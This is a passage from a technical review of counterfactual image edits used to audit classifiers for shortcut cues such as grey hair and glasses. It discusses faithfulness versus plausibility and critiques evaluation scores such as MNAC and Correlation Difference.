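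The Spurious ImageNet dataset contains 75 photographs for each of 100 of the features. A classifier's score measures how well its probability for a class separates these photographs from pictures of the object, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The robust classifier scored 0.63, a large ordinary network trained on the same data scored 0.80, and some networks first trained on a much larger dataset scored above 0.9.

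Like DiG-IN's retrieved photographs, this evidence doesn't depend on a generator. Neuhaus and colleagues also prefer real photographs to covering part of a picture, because an object-shaped mask still reveals the object's outline, and a box large enough to hide the outline can also hide much of the scene.

But the dataset includes a photograph only if at least two of the four classifiers made the mistake, so it can't show how often bird feeders fool a classifier in general. The photographs also don't isolate the cue. Many of the pictures the search returned for "hummingbird" showed red flowers and no feeder, and any feeder in a garden has plants around it.

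In unedited photographs, it is generally hard to separate the effect of one attribute from the effects of others that appear with it. Bjøru and colleagues compared edits that changed one attribute at a time with TCAV, a method that uses labelled examples to learn how a network represents an attribute, then checks whether more of it would raise the score. For a classifier of attractiveness, arched eyebrows got the highest TCAV score, 0.995 for women. Yet adding them to images of women the classifier had labelled unattractive flipped only 3.4% of the labels. One reason for the gap is that TCAV counts any rise in the score, while flipping a label takes a large one. Bjøru and colleagues suggest another reason, that photographs of people with arched eyebrows tend to differ in other ways too.

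An auditor can easily test glasses as a cue by photographing the same people with and without them, under the same light. This isn't possible for grey hair or a receding hairline without a good make-up artist, so for most cues the auditor will need an image editor.

### When the editor has correlations of its own

The separate editor is usually a generative model that has also learned from photographs. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) shows a text-guided editor that, when prompted to give a man bangs, also added traces of make-up and altered his identity. An auditor using this editor to test whether a gender classifier relies on bangs would have been testing make-up as well.

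In the two-attribute model, this can mislead badly. Suppose the editor has learned the correlation of 0.6 and behaves like an edit with a closeness weight of 1. It then adds 0.37 units of age cues for every unit of grey hair. The table gives the results for the three classifiers that could not be told apart using an edited image.

| Weight on age cues | Weight on grey hair | Score change if only hair changes | Score change with this editor |
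|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 1.34 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |

The classifier that ignores hair now seems to use it, and the one that treats grey hair as a sign of youth seems to treat it as a sign of age. The test therefore leaves the same ambiguity it was meant to remove.

A mask helps more here than in a counterfactual edit. If the editor can change only the hair, it can't add wrinkles to the skin. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) limits the editor further. To test whether hair length flips a classifier's predictions, the researchers drew coloured strokes by hand on 160 CelebA faces, using the hair colour where hair should grow and the background colour where hair should be removed. A diffusion model then turned the strokes into realistic hair. The researchers therefore decided what changed and where,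 and the model filled in only the texture. Glasses are harder to change alone because they sit on the skin that matters most for age.

Bjøru and colleagues describe how an editor can also change an attribute it was meant to preserve. StarGAN represents age only as "young" or "not young", so when it edits a fairly old face while keeping the attribute "young", it makes the face younger, whatever the intended edit. If the face was near the decision boundary, this alone can change the classifier's label. The auditor can measure the effect by running the editor with no change requested and scoring the result, much as she would subtract the unguided change.

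The other problem arises when the editor and the classifier were trained on the same photographs. If glasses aren't on the editor's list of attributes, it may add them whenever it ages a face. Adding attributes to the list, as Rasal and colleagues did by giving their model extra labels, reduces this risk.

Testing the editor on its own is also worthwhile. *CASL* (2026) proposes a score that uses a classifier to compare the average change in the intended attribute with the changes in others. But that classifier may itself confuse grey hair with age, so a person should check some of the images too.

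### Unusual faces and cues that work together

Even a perfect editor can produce pictures unlike those the classifier learned from. Young faces with grey hair are rare in CelebA, and Bjøru and colleagues note that their grey-haired pictures look worse than the others, which may have contributed to the flips in the classifier's predictions. DiDAE keeps each component within its observed range, but the combination of components can still fall outside the range of real pictures. How much this matters depends on the cue. Young people with glasses are common, so a classifier's response to them affects real decisions. Its response to a woman with a full beard reveals something about the network but will affect very few people.

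Cues can also matter only in combination. In Bjøru and colleagues' study, the classifier still labelled one young woman "young" in StarGAN's aged version of her face without grey hair or glasses. Adding either grey hair or glasses to the aged face changed the label to "old", although glasses alone almost never flip a label in that study.

The breakdown for grey hair points the same way. It flipped the label of 81% of the men who already wore glasses and 56% of those who didn't. For women the figures were 40% and 18%. There were only 43 men and 15 women with glasses, and they may have looked older to begin with, so the comparison is weak. A better test would make four versions of each face and compare the scores *s*:

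$$s(\text{both})-s(\text{glasses only})-s(\text{grey hair only})+s(\text{neither})$$

If the classifier simply adds the two cues up, this is zero. If one cue strengthens the other, it is positive.

The blond-hair classifier in the DiDAE experiments also combines cues, relying on both hair colour and gender. When an edit changes only one of them, the other still counts towards the original label, and Bender and colleagues describe the outcome as close to a coin toss. An unchanged label may therefore mean only that the second cue outweighed the edited one. For another task, telling crocodiles from lizards, they changed two components at once because changing one often didn't move an image across the decision boundary.

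Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten cues give 1,024 versions of each face. But the counterfactual already contains a combination that flips the label, so the auditor can undo each change separately, keeping the others, and read the score each time. Ten changes take only ten edits. If removing the glasses from the counterfactual returns the woman's label to "young", the classifier was using them in that picture, even if adding them to her original photograph had no effect.

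## Whether correlated changes are a fault, and how they are scored

Suppose changing one attribute at a time has shown that the classifier judges age by wrinkles alone. If the edit also turned the woman's hair grey, that change must have come from the diffusion model. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the edit a bad explanation. Some want an explanation to contain only what comes from the classifier. Others think a counterfactual must be a likely image, which an old face with dark hair may not be. The usual scores for edits reflect one view or the other, so the same grey hair can improve a method's result on one score and worsen it on another.

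### Drawing from what the classifier has learned

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, object to using a separate generator at all. The generator takes over the task of learning what realistic data look like, so the edits may convince people without describing the classifier. In one example, three methods each edited the same handwritten 9 so that the network classified it as a 7 with high confidence. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third, made with a generative model, looked much more like a real 7. We can't tell from the label change alone which edit explains the network best.

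Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define two kinds of counterfactual for a target class *y*⁺. A plausible one is a draw from *p*(*x*|*y*⁺), the true distribution of examples in that class. A faithful one is a draw from *p*_θ(*x*|*y*⁺), the distribution that the classifier, with parameters θ, has learned for the class.

A classifier doesn't produce images, but its scores can be read as a distribution. Altmeyer and colleagues define the energy of an image, *E*_θ(*x*|*y*⁺), as the negative of the classifier's raw score for the class, and treat low-energy images as likely. To draw from this distribution, they start with random numbers and repeat a step known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

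$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j\mid y^+)+\epsilon_j r_j,\qquad r_j\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The gradient term moves the image towards a higher score, and the noise *r* keeps the draws from all ending at the same image. The draws follow *p*_θ exactly only with infinitely many, infinitely small steps, so in practice they are approximate.

The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from a set of these draws, and its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the class. The paper's method, ECCCo, uses no separate generator. It searches for an input that the classifier assigns to the new class, with penalties for distance from the original, high energy and uncertain predictions. The table compares it with REVISE, which searches within the outputs of a generative model. Lower numbers are better, but they can only be compared on the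 same data.

| Data and classifier | Unfaithfulness, ECCCo | Unfaithfulness, REVISE | Implausibility, ECCCo | Implausibility, REVISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing data, ordinary networks | 3.69 | 3.96 | 1.94 | 0.58 |
| Housing data, joint energy models | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Handwritten digits, ordinary network | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.420 | 0.301 |

A joint energy model is a classifier trained both to classify and to generate realistic examples. For these models, using the separate generator did not make the counterfactuals less faithful. For ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were more faithful but much less plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues interpret this as an accurate picture of what those networks have learned.

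### Why a readable image needs some prior

For an ordinary image classifier, draws from *p*_θ may look like noise, because standard training teaches the network to tell classes apart but doesn't lower the score of images that don't look like photographs. In the two-attribute model, the classifier's score for "old" is *w*ᵀ*x*, which keeps rising as *x* moves along *w*. With *w* = (1, 0), Langevin steps would add age cues without limit while the hair value wandered at random. This is faithful in that the hair has no tendency to turn grey, but in a real photograph tens of thousands of pixel values would wander in the same way, and nobody could interpret the result.

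The digit results in the table are consistent with this. The two methods differ by only 2% in unfaithfulness, although their images differ greatly in plausibility. If the network's samples look like noise, every recognisable digit is about equally far from them, so the score can hardly distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

The definition could also give different faithful counterfactuals for two networks that assign the same class probabilities to every image. Adding the same function of the image to all of a network's class scores leaves the class probabilities unchanged, but it changes the energy and therefore the draws.

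*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* tests its method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, with and without the diffusion model on synthetic pictures of a square on a plain background. It measures how many of the prediction flips also occur in a second network trained to imitate the classifier. Removing the diffusion model lowered that share from 96.1% to 41.4%, so more than half of the flips produced without the diffusion model depended on quirks of the classifier's weights.

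One possible solution is to train better classifiers. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) aims to teach models plausible explanations during training, and cites joint energy models as a sign that this can work. This doesn't help an auditor, because retraining produces a different classifier from the one she was asked to examine.

A classifier that has learned its classes well can also produce accompanying changes of its own. Suppose a joint energy model has learned exactly how young and old faces are distributed in the two-attribute model. It then ignores hair when it decides, like the ideal classifier described earlier. But the faces it samples for "old" have greyer hair, so a counterfactual with grey hair is faithful by Altmeyer and colleagues' definition.

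Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithful" differently. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises their 2020 paper as saying that an explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. By that standard the grey hair is misleading, even though no separate generator added it. Removing the generator therefore shows where the change came from, but not whether the classifier uses it.

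### The prior as part of the definition

Vaeth and colleagues take nearly the opposite position. Their definition of a counterfactual has three conditions:

1. It lies within a distance δ of the original.
2. The classifier gives the target class a higher probability than any other class.
3. Its probability under the true data distribution is at least ε.

An adversarial example meets the first two conditions but has a probability of at most ε, so it differs from a counterfactual only in likelihood. Vaeth and colleagues justify this distinction with the idea of a "possible world", which Wachter and colleagues had used. The C-VCE paper similarly presents it as a merit that its generator respects the correlations in the data.

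Whether the definition requires grey hair depends on ε. In the two-attribute model, the edit guided by *w* = (1, 0) moved the woman from (−1, −1) to (1.19, 0.04). Under the correlated prior, that face is about 64% as common as her own. A face with the same age cues and her original dark hair, (1.19, −1), would be about 9% as common. If ε lies between the densities of these two faces, only the greyer one is a counterfactual. If ε is lower, both are, and the darker-haired one is closer to the original. The definition therefore allows accompanying changes but requires them only when the face without them would be too rare.

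This causes a problem when the classifier's fault involves a rare combination of attributes. If a classifier treats a beard as a sign of age on any face, an edit that gives a woman a beard shows the fault. But such faces are very rare in CelebA, so under a strict ε the edit would count as an adversarial example, even though the beard is clearly visible.

The true probability of a photograph is unknown, so Vaeth and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on the same data as the classifier to estimate it. They measure how many more bits per pixel value the model would need to encode the edited image than the original. In sets of 16 CelebA edits that added glasses, adversarial examples needed 1.1 extra bits, while counterfactuals needed 0.4 fewer than the original photographs. On synthetic pictures of sports balls, adversarial examples and counterfactuals scored almost the same, at 0.4 and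 0.3 extra bits respectively. The reduction on faces is probably due partly to denoising, which smooths away fine detail that takes many bits to encode.

Vaeth and colleagues also made edits without the classifier's term but with the closeness term, which isolates the classifier better than DiME's unguided run. On the sports balls, the average distance from the original was 0.7 with the classifier and 0.1 without it. On faces it was 0.6 in both cases. Their method starts from pure noise instead of a partly noised photograph, which may explain why the faces changed so much without the classifier. The result still means that an image can satisfy all three conditions while most of its visible differences from the original have nothing to do with the classifier.

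The paper also introduces "affirmative" examples, which edit a counterfactual back to its original class. For glasses, these were 0.2 from the counterfactual but 0.6 from the photograph. Editing back avoids much of the unrelated change, so the counterfactual and its affirmative may be a better pair for an auditor to compare. But the same generator makes both, so it can still add or remove correlated attributes along with the glasses.

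Augustin and colleagues fall between these positions. They argue for an unconditional generator, accepting a prior on images but wanting all information about the classes to come from the classifier.

### Counterfactuals without a classifier

He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, take the position furthest from Altmeyer and colleagues by leaving the classifier out. They argue that guiding an edit with a classifier introduces the classifier's biases, including its reliance on shortcuts, and they would rather show how the classes really differ. But leaving out the classifier removes the information that an auditor looking for shortcuts wants.

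Their method uses StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, and two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours. A trained module splits each image's code into a "common" part, shared by both sets, and a "salient" part, specific to one of them. During training, two other networks use the common part to make predictions. One learns to predict which set the image came from, and the other learns to predict the salient part. The module learns to make both fail. To edit a scan, the method keeps its common part and swaps in the salient part of a scan from the other set.

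A classifier that was trained on the real scans but not used to make the edits then assigned the intended class to 95.3% of the edits that added a tumour and 91.4% of those that removed one. DiME, which uses the classifier's gradient throughout, reached 94.7% and 74.1%. So a method that doesn't use a classifier can flip its decisions as reliably as one designed to explain it, and a high flip rate is weak evidence that an edit shows what the classifier uses.

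He and Gori's images can show how two sets of images differ. That may be enough for a doctor who wants to see what a tumour would look like in a particular brain, and it gives a researcher candidate cues to test. But if all the tumour scans came from one hospital, the contrast typical of its scanner would also count as salient, and the swap would change it along with the tumour. He and Gori acknowledge that their method, like all recent methods of this kind, can't identify the true factors or discover causes without strong assumptions. The method also doesn't fully separate the common part from the salient part, since a simple classifier could still guess the set from the common part 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

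The images can't explain a particular classifier. The same swap would produce the same wrinkles, grey hair and glasses in the woman's photograph whether the classifier uses all three or only one. Replacing the classifier with a random one would change only the label on the result.

### Counting the changed attributes

The most common score for accompanying changes on faces is the mean number of attributes changed (MNAC). An oracle classifier predicts whether each of the 40 CelebA attributes is present before and after each edit, and the score is the average number of predictions that differ. Papers usually treat a lower number as better.

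Jeanneret and colleagues reported an MNAC of 3.72 for DiME's smile edits and 3.13 for its age edits. They compared it with DiVE, an earlier method that follows gradients in the compressed code of a generative model. The original DiVE flipped only 44.6% of the smile labels, so they let it run longer, which raised the flip rate to 92.0% and gave MNACs of 4.63 for smile and 4.27 for age. In the CECAS comparison described earlier, DiME's age edits instead changed more attributes than its smile edits, which suggests that the score depends a lot on the images, classifiers and oracle used.

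Counting every change as bad makes sense if the classifier uses only the intended attribute. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that if it also uses spurious cues, a method that reveals all of them gets a higher, and so worse, MNAC than one that edits only the main feature and hides the fault. An adversarial example that flips the target classifier but not the oracle would get a nearly perfect score of 0.

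The score also can't distinguish changes driven by the classifier from changes introduced by the diffusion model. The woman's grey hair adds one to the count either way.

### Comparing the changes with the data

Jeanneret and colleagues proposed Correlation Difference to correct this. For an edit aimed at attribute *q*, such as smiling, they first record the signed change in every attribute *a*:

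$$\delta_a(x)=O_a(M_q(x))-O_a(x)$$

Here *M*_q(*x*) is the edited image and *O*_a is the oracle's answer for attribute *a*, which is 0 or 1. The change is therefore 1 if the edit adds the attribute, −1 if it removes it and 0 otherwise. They then compute the correlation between δ_q and δ_a over all successful edits, *c*ᴹ_qa, and compare it with the correlation *c*_qa between the two labels in the dataset:

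$$\mathrm{CD}=\sum_a\bigl|\,c_{qa}-c^{M}_{qa}\bigr|$$

DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE 2.36, where lower is better. Averaged over the 39 attributes other than the intended one, both scores are about 0.06 per attribute, and they differ by less than 0.002. Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that the MNAC figures exaggerated DiME's advantage.

The formula is computed from the data and the edits, and the target classifier affects it only by determining which edits count as successful. With an accurate oracle, a program that ignored the classifier and replaced every photograph with another chosen at random from the dataset would get a perfect score of 0, whatever the classifier uses. Each change would be the difference between the labels of two unrelated faces. Taking these differences doubles both the variance of each label and the covariance between labels, so the changes have the same correlation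 as the labels in the data.

Counting only the replacements that flip the label changes this somewhat. If half the faces smile and the classifier recognises smiles correctly, this restriction multiplies each correlation by a factor between 1 and 1.41, so the score is at most 0.41 times the sum of the absolute correlations in the data. A method that changed only the smile would score the whole sum.

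The two-attribute model gives the same result for guided edits. Each face starts as a draw from the correlated prior and moves towards the opposite label, with the same settings as before (κ = 1 and λ = 4) and the random scatter of individual draws included. For simplicity, the formula uses attribute values instead of yes/no answers. Age cues and grey hair have a correlation of 0.6 in the data.

| Classifier and edit | Correlation of the changes | Hair's contribution to the score |
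|---|---|---|
| Ignores hair, but the prior changes it | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Uses hair as much as age cues | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Ignores hair, and the edit leaves it alone | 0 | 0.60 |

Correlation Difference gives the best score to the edit that would mislead an auditor and the worst to the edit that correctly leaves the hair alone. It would measure how well edits reveal a classifier's correlations if the classifier had learned exactly those in the data. A classifier trained to avoid a shortcut has not, and auditors often want to find out whether a classifier has learned the shortcut.

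### The oracle's own correlations

Both scores depend on the oracle detecting each attribute separately. Jeanneret and colleagues used a face-recognition network that they retrained on CelebA's labels. They note that earlier work assumed the attributes in standard datasets were not entangled, which would make a classifier trained on them a safe oracle, and they consider this assumption largely wrong.

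An oracle that has learned to recognise men partly by the absence of lipstick may change its "Male" prediction when an edit only removes lipstick. MNAC then counts two changes where a person sees one, and Correlation Difference records a link between lipstick and gender that the edit didn't make. In the two-attribute model, suppose the oracle's grey-hair score is the true value plus 0.3 times the age cues. An edit that raises the age cues by 1.80 and leaves the hair alone would raise that score by 0.54.

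The confusion can also hide a fault. If the target classifier and the oracle have both learned from CelebA to associate glasses with age, both may classify a young face as old after an edit that adds only glasses. The edit would then count as a success in oracle target accuracy, although a person would still see a young face. Training the oracle on different photographs would reduce this risk, as would having people label a sample of the edits.

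### Scores that measure agreement with the classifier

More recent scores test the classifier's response more directly. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* proposes the non-adversarial rate, the share of successful edits that also flip the prediction of a copy of the classifier. The copy is trained to imitate the classifier but starts from different weights, so an edit that exploits a quirk of the original's weights should fail on it. The figures of 96.1% and 41.4% above come from this test.

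DiME's non-adversarial rate was 91.0% for an ordinary smile classifier. When the researchers planted a copyright tag that correlated with smiling, the rate fell to 12.4%, though DiME still flipped 88.5% of the labels. Smooth Counterfactual Explorer reached 100%, but the test probably favours it, because it already follows the gradients of an imitating network and the test uses a second such network.

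A high non-adversarial rate doesn't mean that the classifier uses every visible change. If an edit adds wrinkles and grey hair and the wrinkles alone flip the label, they will flip the copy's label too. In a newer comparison, Bender and colleagues tested a diffusion autoencoder that changes make-up and gender along with hair colour when used to change blond hair. Its non-adversarial rate was 95.4%, but its score on a further measure, unbiasedness, was only 24.0%. Retraining the classifier on these edits removed an average of 5.0% of its errors, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points between runs, so there was no clear benefit. Bender and colleagues describe such scores as necessary but not sufficient.

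The 2025 paper also proposes a dominant rate, which comes closer to measuring reliance. For two competing features, it divides how often the edits change the dominant one by how often that feature dominates the classifier's decision. A value near 100% means the edits track the classifier. In the pictures of squares, the square's brightness defined the label but was correlated with the background's brightness in the training data, and the classifier had learned to use the background. The dominant rate was 0% for DiME, 36.7% for ACE and 103.9% for Smooth Counterfactual Explorer. DiME flipped only about a third of the labels, and none of those edits changed the background, the cue the classifier mainly relied on. Researchers must know both features in advance to compute the score, so it only works for planted or synthetic shortcuts.

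*Looking in the mirror* (2025) calculates the internal features and class probabilities that an edit should produce in the classifier, then scores the edit by how far the finished image's values are from these targets. Other methods don't set such targets, so the paper could score only its own method. The score would also barely reflect the grey hair, because a change that the classifier ignores hardly affects its internal features.

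The generator can affect even a score meant to describe the classifier. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains predictions about time series, warns that a more powerful generator can raise measured faithfulness, so it tests the generator separately. Its generator's uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated on the same kinds of data for which its explanations scored as most faithful.

None of these scores shows which of the changed attributes the classifier responds to. The auditor can test this by undoing the changes one at a time. She could then report the wrinkles as a cue and the grey hair as an accompanying change, and still include the picture with both for readers who want to see what an old face is likely to look like.
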